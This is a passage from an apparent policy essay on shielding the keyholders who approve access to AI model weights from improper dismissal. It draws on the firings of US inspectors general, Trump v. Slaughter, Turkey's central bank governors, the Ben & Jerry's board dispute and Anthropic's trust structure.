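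The dismissals took effect anyway, because the heads of the agencies cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Storch v. Hegseth*. Whatever the legal force of a two-sentence email, an inspector who can't log in or enter the building can't investigate. A company could likewise stop a keyholder from acting if its staff could disable the keyholder's device or account.

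The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump for the missing notice and reasons, but eight months later he had not replied. Grassley, the Republican, had said the day after the dismissals that there might be good reason for them, but that he wanted an explanation. In 2020, by contrast, he had threatened to hold up two of Trump's nominees until the White House explained that year's removals.

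The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith had foreseen this weak response. Goldsmith (2025), in *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General*, argued that the dismissals were probably lawful even though Trump had ignored the notice rule, because the rule probably infringed the president's constitutional power to remove officials. He thought the limits on acting replacements were more likely to survive in court, since Congress has more control over temporary appointments than over removals. But he expected no legal protection to preserve the inspectors' independence unless Congress fought for it.

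The limits on acting replacements have had a modest effect, narrowing the choice of successor without protecting the acting head from removal. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* reports that by September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three inspectors' offices, which the law permits if the new person already works in such an office. One of the three replaced was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts.

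### The ruling against reinstatement

Eight of the dismissed inspectors, including Ware and Grimm, sued on 12 February 2025. Two days later they asked for an emergency order returning them to work, and Judge Ana Reyes refused it the same day. According to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*, the government argued that the law did not make a president wait 30 days after notifying Congress before removing an inspector. It also argued that limits on the president's power to remove inspectors were unconstitutional.

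By the time Reyes ruled, Trump had nominated new inspectors general for five of the eight agencies. The Senate had confirmed one nominee, Cheryl Mason, for the Department of Veterans Affairs. She had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, whom she would now oversee.

In her ruling of 24 September 2025, Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious." But she refused to reinstate the inspectors, because a court orders reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or a later judgment can't remedy.

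The judge gave two reasons for finding no irreparable harm. First, if Trump had followed the law, the inspectors would have kept their duties for only 30 more days, and losing 30 days of work was not irreparable. Second, if she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the required notice and reasons, then lawfully remove them a month later. She wrote that the inspectors had "deserved better from their government", but that she could do no more for them.

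The reasoning exposes a weakness in any rule that only delays a dismissal. If an official can be lawfully dismissed on 30 days' notice, a court may treat the harm of an unlawful dismissal as the loss of 30 days in office. A for-cause rule protects the rest of the term, so an official dismissed in breach of it loses much more. Lisa Cook, whom the Federal Reserve Act protects in this way, stayed in office while her case continued. Other differences between the two cases may also have mattered, but a drafter should expect courts to give a weaker remedy for breaking a rule that only delays dismissal.

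Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, because that case might affect whether the notice rule was valid. She thought the precedents limiting a president's removal power were on thin and "rapidly melting" ice (Law&Crime, *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*). The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*).

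The inspectors' case then resumed. On 20 July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare requests to decide it without a trial and to schedule a conference for the week of 24 August. By then, eighteen months after the emails, the inspectors had won no remedy. Even a win on back pay would do little to deter a rich employer, since 30 days' pay for a keyholder earning $150,000 a year is about $12,300.

### Keeping the seat during the notice period

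A notice-and-reasons rule can do more for keyholders than it did for inspectors general, but only if its drafter closes the gaps that presidents used. The first gap is forced leave. When an inspector is put on leave, investigations lose a month, but someone can often resume them later. Putting a keyholder on leave is more serious, because a compliant replacement could use that month to approve copying the weights.

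The key share should therefore stay valid throughout the notice period, and nobody else should receive a working share for the same seat. The second requirement matters more, because the leaders need someone who will approve to hold a new share. The old share should still keep working, because the keyholder may want to approve legitimate requests or may have to take part in decisions about the other keyholders.

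The charter should forbid the company to suspend a keyholder during the notice period, whatever it calls the suspension. The president's exception for threats to "the interest of the government" would be dangerous in the charter, since lab leaders could say that any refusal by a keyholder threatens the company. The other keyholders can already suspend a keyholder in an emergency, such as a stolen key share or a bribe.

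The charter also has to limit overlapping notice periods. Suppose all seven keyholders in a 4-of-7 scheme refuse a request, and the leaders can choose the successors. If the leaders send four notices on the same day, they can have the four replacements they need after a single notice period. Notice therefore lacks the main advantage of staggered terms, which make replacing a large majority of refusers much slower than replacing one.

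Allowing only one notice at a time restores that advantage. If each notice lasts N days and the leaders need m replacements, they must wait

mN days

instead of N. The table gives the wait for three notice periods.

| Notice period | One replacement | Four, all notices at once | Four, one notice at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | 360 days |
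| 180 days | 180 days | 180 days | 720 days |

Leaders who need only one more approval have to wait for only one notice period. Thirty days seems too short for an outside body to read the reasons, hear the keyholder and go to court if the leaders ignore that body. Ninety days is more realistic. A lazy or difficult keyholder would then stay for three months after the company had lost patience, which is tolerable when six others hold shares.

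### Giving someone outside the power to act

Congress could not veto a removal, but the 30 days' notice gave it time to hold hearings, refuse funds or block nominees. The record suggests that notice works only while the outside body receiving it is willing to risk a political fight and the person ordering the removal cares about the result. In 2020 the senators' letter about Atkinson did not save his job, and in 2025 Trump didn't answer.

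A university or charity that receives notice of a keyholder's removal from an AI company would have much less leverage than Congress, so the company's charter has to supply some. At a minimum, the charter should allow the outside body to publish the notice and require it to investigate, as the House once wanted the Comptroller General to do after every removal of an inspector general. If the investigation is automatic, the body doesn't have to decide whether to confront the company. But publicity and a critical report might not stop company leaders who wanted the weights badly enough.

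Either of two powers for an outside body would protect keyholders more than requiring notice and reasons. The body could choose the successor, so the company's leaders could dismiss a keyholder for any reason but couldn't count on getting a more compliant one. Or it could cancel the dismissal. The company could then no longer dismiss keyholders at will, but it might find this easier to accept than a for-cause rule, because it would only have to persuade the outside body that a change was sensible, without proving misconduct.

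If the outside body can cancel a dismissal, the charter must specify what happens when that body does nothing. Under the inspectors general rule, a removal goes ahead if Congress does nothing. A keyholder's dismissal should instead lapse unless the outside body approves it in writing before the notice period ends. Leaders would then gain nothing if the outside body failed to act because it was distracted, short of money or afraid of them.

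The outside body also needs reasons it can check. "Lost confidence" satisfied the courts in Walpin's case, partly because the Act gave them no standard for judging an explanation. Even "detailed and case-specific reasons" leaves room for argument, as Grassley's complaint about Biden's letter showed. A charter can avoid much of this by listing what every notice must contain:

- the specific acts or omissions behind the dismissal, with dates and the supporting documents;
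- every request the keyholder refused or questioned in the previous twelve months;
- the name of each person who proposed the dismissal, and any interest that person has in a pending request.

The last item comes from Linick's case. Trump's letter to Congress did not mention that Pompeo had requested the removal, so this came out through the press. The keyholder should also be able to send the outside body a reply and a record of pending requests without going through the company. Otherwise the outside body may see only the leaders' version.

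### Making an improper dismissal void

The law on removing inspectors general was easier for a president to break than to follow. It stated no penalty, and following it meant waiting 30 days and giving Congress reasons it could criticise. A president who ignored it could have the inspectors out of the building the same day, and any back pay they might win would come later, from public funds.

A keyholder charter should state that a dismissal without proper notice has no effect. The keyholder then remains in office, any share issued to a successor is invalid, and approvals given with that share do not count towards the k required. The inspectors had to ask Judge Reyes to reinstate them, whereas a keyholder would only ask a court to confirm that they were still in office. This term doesn't guarantee a court order in time, since a judge may still require proof of irreparable harm, but the keyholder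 could cite the risk that someone would copy the weights before the case ended.

The charter should also address Reyes's second point, that the inspectors could lawfully lose their jobs again a month after reinstatement. After an improper dismissal, the charter could bar the leaders from sending that keyholder another notice for a year. Breaking the rule would then delay a removal by at least a year if the keyholder won, compared with 90 days for obeying it. A court would also have a better reason to act, because reinstatement would protect the keyholder's job for far more than a month.

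Declaring a dismissal void does little if the machines holding the weights still accept the successor's approval. The agency heads in 2025 did not wait for a court to decide whether the emails were valid, and a company's engineers might not either. The system should therefore refuse a successor's share until the outside body has signed a statement that the notice period has ended and the dismissal is valid. Who is technically able to issue new shares then matters as much as the wording of the notice rule.

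## Protecting keyholders by statute after the 2026 Supreme Court ruling

Congress could make keyholders federal officials instead of leaving their protection to a company's charter. Lab leaders would then have no power to dismiss them. Until recently, Congress could also have stopped the president from dismissing them without cause, as it did for members of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that protection unconstitutional, so the president could now probably dismiss a federal keyholder without cause.

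### The 1935 rule for independent commissions

The FTC, which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, became the standard example of an independent commission because of a dismissal in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative Republican commissioner two years into a seven-year term, to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay.

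An earlier case, *Myers v. United States* (1926), favoured Roosevelt. It held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because officials who carry out the laws act for the president. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the court unanimously decided that the FTC was different because it filled in the details of statutes for Congress and helped courts to settle cases. The court called these tasks "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and held that they used no part of the executive power, so Congress could protect the commissioners from removal. It added that an official who can be fired at will cannot be relied on to stay independent of the person who can fire them.

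Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protections, but the court gradually weakened the reasoning behind its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. In 1988 it conceded that the FTC's original powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2020 it struck down the removal protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. The 1935 precedent still covered commissions with several members when Donald Trump returned to office.

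### The dismissals and the wait for a ruling

In January 2025 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump named a new chair, and the previous one resigned, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March Trump dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

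Slaughter and Bedoya both sued, but Bedoya resigned to take another job, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Slaughter won an order on 17 July returning her to office. An appeals court suspended the order, then restored it in early September, but the chief justice suspended it again within days. On 22 September the Supreme Court kept her out of office until it had decided the case, in a short order that gave no reasons (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025). Three justices dissented. She was out of office for most of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the final ruling, although the lower courts had followed the law as it then stood.

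The Supreme Court had already explained its approach on 22 May in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025). That case concerned Gwynne Wilcox, the dismissed labor board member, and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The majority thought that both boards probably exercised "considerable executive power", and that letting a dismissed official keep using that power could harm the government more than losing the work would harm the official. In July, the court treated *Wilcox* as settling a similar dispute over the Consumer Product Safety Commission in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025).

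Justice Elena Kagan objected that the majority should have weighed the public's interest in having the independent boards that Congress had designed, rather than Wilcox's and Harris's interest in keeping their "nifty jobs". Her argument would be even stronger for a keyholder, since no later judgment can undo the copying of weights. Under *Wilcox*, though, a federal keyholder who sued over their removal would probably remain out of office until the case was decided.

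That outcome is not certain. Lisa Cook stayed at the Federal Reserve during her case, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the court also let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, keep working while she challenged her removal. The court did not decide in the Perlmutter order whether her removal was lawful.

An appeals court upheld the dismissals of Wilcox and Harris on 5 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested *Humphrey's Executor* might now protect only purely advisory agencies. The dissenting judge counted about 33 agencies that would lose their independence. The docket for *Wilcox v. Trump* (2026) shows that Wilcox petitioned the Supreme Court on 27 June 2026, two days before it ruled against Slaughter.

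### The majority's reasoning

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. Other officials help the president use that power, and voters can hold the president responsible for what those officials do only if the president can dismiss them.

Roberts found support in the "Decision of 1789". When the first Congress created the first departments, it deleted a clause letting the president remove a department's head. Supporters of the removal power feared that the clause would seem to grant a power the Constitution had already given the president. Roberts concluded that Congress can't restrict this power because Congress didn't grant it.

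He then listed what the FTC does. It writes rules that bind businesses, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues in federal court, where it has won judgments in the billions of dollars. He wrote that these are all uses of executive power, because an agency uses that power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The court overruled the 1935 decision except for the idea that a body with no executive power might keep its protection.

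Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the old rule when it designed these agencies. Roberts replied that insulating an agency from the president does not free it from politics, because the agency often becomes more dependent on Congress. His point applies to keyholders too, since an official whom nobody can dismiss still needs a budget, and the committee that controls it may have its own views about a company's model.

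### The dissent and the exceptions

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution has no provision on removing executive officials except by impeachment. She thought the first Congress had decided only that the president could dismiss officials when no statute addressed removal, not that a statute could never limit this power. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had since built a large part of the government on the assumption that statutes could limit it, contrary to the majority's view.

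She also warned that a commission's other safeguards depend on protection from removal. Without it, a president can defeat a requirement for members from both parties by firing the other party's members, end a fixed term early, or reduce a commission to its chair. The FTC had only two members left when she wrote, both Republicans.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried that the president now holds the great power Congress gave independent agencies on the understanding that presidents would not control it. The president can veto any attempt to take that power back.

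If Congress created a federal keyholder with removal protection, a court could likewise strike down only the protection. The office would then keep its say over the weights, but the president would control it. The Supreme Court has usually left the rest of a statute standing in such cases, although the *Slaughter* majority did not have to decide that question for the FTC. A drafter should therefore state what happens if the protection is struck down. For example, the federal keyholders' approvals could stop counting until a named body outside the federal government had filled their seats.

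The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception. On the same day, in Cook's case, the court upheld the protection for its governors because the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept outside the president's control. The Congressional Research Service suggests that other agencies may need a similar precedent from the founding era. It is unclear whether the exception would cover keyholders if Congress placed them inside the Federal Reserve, because control of model weights has nothing to do with monetary policy. Sotomayor asked what happens to the exception if Congress adds functions that the early banks lacked, and the majority did not answer.

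The majority also left open whether its ruling covers specialist courts such as the Tax Court. It did not address ordinary civil servants or "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the court did not decide whether the past actions of these agencies remain valid. A company could use that uncertainty to challenge a federal keyholder's refusal in court.

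### Whether a federal keyholder would exercise executive power

If a statute forbade companies to unlock certain weights without a federal office's approval, the office would apply a standard set by Congress to a private company's request, and its refusal would stop the company from using its own property. That looks very much like executing a congressional mandate against a private party. It also resembles the licensing done by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sotomayor listed among the agencies that the ruling will probably bring under the president's control.

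A keyholder arguably would not hold executive power, because it would not write rules, decide charges or bring lawsuits, the three things Roberts listed. It would only withhold a key share, as a bank might refuse to open a safe-deposit box without a second signature. The majority also accepted that a body Congress creates does not necessarily hold executive power, and gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples. If a company joined the scheme voluntarily, the keyholder's power to refuse would come mainly from its agreement with the company.

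The first argument seems stronger for a compulsory scheme. A court that has rejected finer distinctions is unlikely to accept one between making rules and refusing permission, and the company would experience the refusal as regulation. A voluntary scheme has a better chance, but an official who applies a federal statute to decide when to refuse may still be exercising executive power. Congress could avoid the problem by making the office purely advisory, but an adviser would have no power to keep the weights locked. A drafter should assume that the president will be able to dismiss federal keyholders, and look for other protections that would still work.

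### Devices that survive

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies several tools the ruling leaves to Congress. The court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies act. Congress can require a minimum number of an agency's members to be present, or a supermajority to approve a decision. The Senate can also refuse to confirm a nominee. The table applies these tools and the older safeguards to federal keyholders who exercise executive power.

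| Device | What the president can do | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|
| Limited grounds for removal | Dismiss a keyholder without cause | Probably none |
| Fixed, staggered terms | End any term early | Little |
| Limit on seats per party | Dismiss the other party's keyholders | The president's party can't take more than its share of seats |
| Senate confirmation | Keep proposing compliant nominees | The Senate can reject them |
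| Fixed number of approvals | Dismiss everyone who refuses | Empty seats supply no approvals |

The last two work best together. In a 5-of-7 scheme where four keyholders refuse, the president could dismiss all four immediately. Three would remain, but the statute would still require five approvals, so the Senate would have to confirm two compliant replacements first.

This protection depends on the Senate's willingness to reject nominees, and a Senate led by the president's party may confirm both within weeks. The statute should bar acting keyholders, because the president could install them without Senate confirmation. It can't remove the president's constitutional power to make temporary appointments during Senate recesses, but the Senate can keep its recesses too short for the president to use that power.

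Congress might also attach a keyholder's seat to an office that the president can't fill, so that a dismissal would leave the seat empty. Roberts discussed a similar example from the founding era. The Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790, included the vice president and the chief justice. Roberts wrote that a president could have dropped either from the commission but could not have appointed a different vice president or chief justice to fill the seat, and he saw no constitutional problem with that. He was describing history, not ruling on such a design, and a court might object if the arrangement left the president unable to find enough keyholders.

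A fixed threshold doesn't protect a company from a president who wants its model locked. In a 5-of-7 scheme with seven federal keyholders, a president could dismiss three and leave four, too few to approve anything. A president could threaten this to make a company change its products or drop a lawsuit. Gorsuch feared that presidents would use their new control over regulators against businesses that had fallen out of favour.

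### When the president is the insider to fear

Federal keyholders could still restrain lab leaders, because a chief executive can't dismiss them and a president who distrusts the company has no reason to do so on its behalf. The ruling matters much more if the president is the person who might misuse the model, because the keyholders would then have to refuse someone who can dismiss them.

The ruling also changes how a drafter should count seats. Three federal agencies might once have counted as three independent appointers, but if the president can dismiss the head of each, all three seats belong to one appointer. The caps that apply to any other appointer then limit the seats under the president's control to three in a 4-of-7 scheme and two in a 5-of-7 scheme.

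Those limits assume that the president and the lab leaders act separately. They may not, for example if a company depends on government contracts and the president wants an unrestricted version of its model. If the leaders fill L seats, the safer rule is

L + F ≤ k − 1.

In a 4-of-7 scheme where the leaders fill two seats, only one of the other five can be federal. The remaining four should belong to bodies that neither side can control.

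The ruling doesn't prevent a company from promising to dismiss its own keyholders only for cause, even though Congress can't impose that limit on the president. Article II governs people who exercise the federal government's executive power, and a keyholder whose authority comes from a company's charter exercises none. A state could also create a protected office under its own constitution, though a federal law might override it.

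Calling a keyholder private won't help defend its protection from removal if its power comes from a federal statute. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, as a private non-profit corporation, but the Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from removal in 2010 because that protection left them too far from the president's control. A law that required every AI company to appoint protected keyholders, and told those keyholders when to refuse, could face a similar challenge.

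### Changing the law first: Turkey's central bank

A government can remove officials' protection from dismissal by rewriting the rules, even where the constitution allows that protection. Turkey's central bank law used to give the governor a five-year term and allow early dismissal only on narrow grounds, such as being unable to do the job. In July 2018 the country moved to a presidential system, and decrees issued at the time gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan the power to appoint the governor alone, shortened the term to four years and made it possible for him to dismiss a governor early.

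The first dismissal came a year later, on 6 July 2019, when Erdoğan removed Murat Çetinkaya, whose original term ran until 2020. Erdoğan complained that Çetinkaya had not cut interest rates when told to. Less than three weeks later, under Murat Uysal, the bank cut its main rate from 24% to 19.75%. Erdoğan dismissed Uysal in November 2020, after a steep fall in the Turkish lira. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised rates, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after an increase to 19%. Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had criticised high rates in a newspaper column and began cutting them that September.

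Uysal's dismissal shows that a compliant official isn't safe either, since a president may want someone to blame when the policy goes badly. Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the provision on early dismissal in 2024, years after all three governors had left office.

Slaughter lost her protection because the court held that Congress had never had the power to grant it, while the Turkish governors had valid protection until the government changed the rules and then used its new powers. A clause that exempts serving keyholders from later amendments would protect them from an ordinary change in the law, but a determined legislature could repeal that clause too. The limits on dismissing central bank governors in the European Union are harder to remove because they are in the EU's treaties, which no member state can amend alone.

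## Binding a private company to the protection

A company's leaders can change the rules and then remove the keyholder, as Turkey's president did with central bank governors. A removal clause therefore protects keyholders only as well as the document that contains it, so a drafter needs to know who can change that document and who can sue if the company breaks it. At the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, independent directors could lose their seats only if most of their colleagues asked for it. In December 2025 a new owner changed the bylaws, and by late January every independent director was gone.

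### Six places to put the protection

The table gives the usual legal position in the United States. For company documents, it follows the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both incorporated.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can usually sue |
|---|---|---|
| Employment or service contract | The company and the keyholder together | Either of them |
| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board alone | Shareholders and directors |
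| Corporate charter | The board and shareholders together | Shareholders and directors |
| Outside trust | Whoever the trust agreement names | Trustees and anyone else the agreement names |
| Agreement with a regulator | The company and the regulator together | The regulator |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names |

A contract is the easiest protection to get, but it is also the cheapest for the company to break. If the company ends it early, a court will normally award the keyholder lost pay instead of ordering the company to take the keyholder back. Removing a keyholder who earns $150,000 a year and has four years left would cost the company about $600,000 at most. The company can also pay the keyholder to leave, and nobody else has a right to object.

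Bylaws are a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and directors' qualifications. Most Delaware companies let the board amend them without a shareholder vote, so the board could quickly remove a protection that appears only there.

The corporate charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, overrides the bylaws where the two conflict. Changing it takes a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares, unless the charter requires more. Lab leaders who control the board and enough shares can therefore change it easily. But Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would harm the special rights of that class. A company can therefore issue a single special share, which need not carry a dividend or any other votes, to an outside body and attach the keyholder protections to it. The outside body can then veto changes to the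 protections and can sue as a shareholder.

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce that balance, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares.

### Delaware's rule on removing directors

Delaware law normally lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove any director at any time, with or without cause. On a staggered board, directors are divided into two or three groups whose terms end in different years, and shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. Without the for-cause requirement, a new majority owner could defeat the staggering by removing all the directors at once.

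A company that gives up staggered board terms can't keep a rule that directors are removable only for cause. VAALCO Energy, an oil company, tried to keep such a rule for a board elected every year, and Delaware's Court of Chancery struck it down in 2015.

Making the keyholders directors would bring them under this rule, but shareholders would elect their successors. With three groups of directors, whoever controls the vote can replace a majority of the board over two successive annual meetings. Directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders, which could make a refusal that costs the company money harder to defend. Copying the rule into the terms of a separate keyholder office seems better.

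The copy should include its own list of grounds for removal, because Delaware's statute doesn't define cause. In a 1957 case about the film company Loew's, the Court of Chancery required specific charges and a chance to answer them. It also accepted that a planned campaign to harass management could be cause, and lab leaders might describe a keyholder's repeated refusals as such a campaign.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

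Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the board's terms in detail.

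The Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and chair by majority vote. Only a majority of the independent directors could ask for one of them to be removed. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. It also promised not to prevent the board from doing its job, and agreed that Ben & Jerry's could obtain an injunction against a breach.

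For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it even stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

### How the owner got round the board

Anuradha Mittal joined the Ben & Jerry's board in 2007 and became its chair in 2018. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, because it objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not agreed to this and told the press so, but the staff who ran the website answered to the chief executive.

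At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The company's market value fell by almost $10 billion over a short period, although Unilever had just published disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger by giving him the rights he needed to run the business permanently in Israel and the West Bank, including the brand's Hebrew name. The board's power over licences did not stop Unilever from handing over the business.

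Lab leaders could try to get around the keyholders by selling or transferring a locked model to a friendly company that has none. Any sale, licence or transfer of the weights should therefore require keyholder approval, and the recipient should have to accept the same rules.

The directors sued Unilever in 2022, settled, and sued again in November 2024. They alleged at various points that Unilever had withheld their pay and threatened to sue them personally. Unilever denied the second lawsuit's claims.

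### Six departures in six weeks

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Shortly beforehand, Magnum said that an internal investigation had found Mittal no longer fit to serve. She refused to resign. Under the 2000 terms, Magnum could not dismiss her unless most of the independent directors requested it.

Magnum instead changed the qualifications for directors. On 15 December, a week after Magnum's shares began trading, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on directors' service, counting years already served. BNN Bloomberg reported that the limit made three directors ineligible. Mittal left at once, and Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson had to leave by the end of the year. The new bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of business integrity. Fried and Reiter recount that the remaining independent directors resigned rather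 than sign.

By 23 January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum had also reportedly blocked a new director whom the independents had chosen. It planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors. After that the board could go back to choosing its own members, but the owner would have picked the chair who rebuilt it.

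A nine-year limit is reasonable in itself, and Mittal had served for about eighteen years. But the owner introduced the limit during a dispute and applied it to people already in office, which made it a way to remove opponents. A code of conduct can work just as well, since the owner writes it and can include terms that opponents won't accept. A keyholder charter that restricts only "removal" still allows both methods.

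A Delaware court might have treated the term limit differently. In *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010), the state's Supreme Court rejected a bylaw that would have pushed out sitting directors by shrinking the board. It held that a director's term ends only when the director resigns, is removed or is replaced by a properly elected successor. But Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont company, and a determined leader could find a state with more permissive law.

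### Which claims the directors may bring

The directors asked to add the bylaw changes to their lawsuit. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They could challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments Unilever had allegedly missed.

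The directors could therefore still contest the term limit, but eight months after it took effect no court had decided whether it was valid. The ruling also shows how a strong promise can fail when nobody is in a position to enforce it. The 2000 agreement provided for an injunction, but it gave the right to seek one to Ben & Jerry's, which the defendant owned. A keyholder charter should give the right to sue to each keyholder personally and to every body that appoints one.

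### The case against guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from Ben & Jerry's, one that counts against insulating keyholders at all. Their "guardians" are people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter think guardians may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because founders, employees and investors all push for profit. But a company can reward managers for raising profits, while it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. Nothing therefore disciplines guardians, and nobody can replace them when they make bad decisions.

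At Ben & Jerry's, the directors cost Unilever a great deal and left Zinger with permanent rights in place of a licence. OpenAI's directors, who apparently dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 partly over safety, took him back after about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Some of the researchers best known for caring about safety later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors of both companies harmed or endangered investors and got the opposite of what they wanted.

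The sample is small, since Fried and Reiter identify only three companies with such guardians, the third being Anthropic. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The two failures can equally support the opposite conclusion, that the guardians had too little power, because the directors' decisions backfired only when Unilever could give away the business and OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft.

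A keyholder scheme can answer the objection fairly well with narrow duties, reviewable grounds for removal and fixed terms. Keyholders can refuse a listed request, but they can't dismiss a chief executive, cancel a contract or speak for the company. An outside panel can remove a keyholder who takes bribes or stops responding. A single seven-year term would have ended Mittal's service in 2014, seven years before the dispute. If outside bodies fill the seats, they can also correct a bad choice at the next vacancy, which nobody outside the Ben & Jerry's board could do.

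These limits work best against a board that drifts into new causes, though even narrow duties need someone to enforce them. Ben & Jerry's listed eleven social priorities, such as sustainable farming, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter think the decision on Israel fell outside those limits, but the parties settled the first lawsuit before a court ruled on this.

The answer is weaker when keyholders stay within their duties but are wrong. Keyholders can never be removed for refusing, so four stubborn keyholders in a 4-of-7 scheme could keep a valuable model locked until some of their terms ended. Their refusal could also backfire if employees left for a company without keyholders, or if a competitor built what the keyholders had blocked. Fried and Reiter make this point about guardians in general. No charter can prevent these outcomes, because a charter binds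 only one company.

### Anthropic's trust and the shareholder override

Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy is a "kill switch" that lets investors end the arrangement, and Anthropic has one. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A supermajority of shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, so it could presumably also dismiss the trustees and the directors they chose. Advisers to the trust called this power a failsafe in 2023 and said the required supermajority would grow over time.

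Fried and Reiter report that Anthropic has not revealed the percentage. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such override in the corporate charter in force in early October 2026, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how secure the trustees' positions were.

A supermajority can also be easy to reach if a company's leaders hold many of the votes. Suppose that they hold 50.1%, the share that Anthropic's flotation plan sets aside for its founders on general shareholder matters, and that those votes count towards an override. The leaders could reach two-thirds with only a third of the other shareholders' votes, and 85% with about 70% of them. The other shareholders could not use the override without the leaders. If investors insist on an override for a keyholder scheme, it should exclude the leaders'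 votes and let the outside bodies choose successors. Investors could then remove a group of keyholders who refused everything, but could not install compliant ones.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market flotation, says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. But one of the trust's four seats is "designated", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. The trust is therefore sure of its choice in only three of the board's seven seats. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026)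 may be referring to this arrangement when it says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

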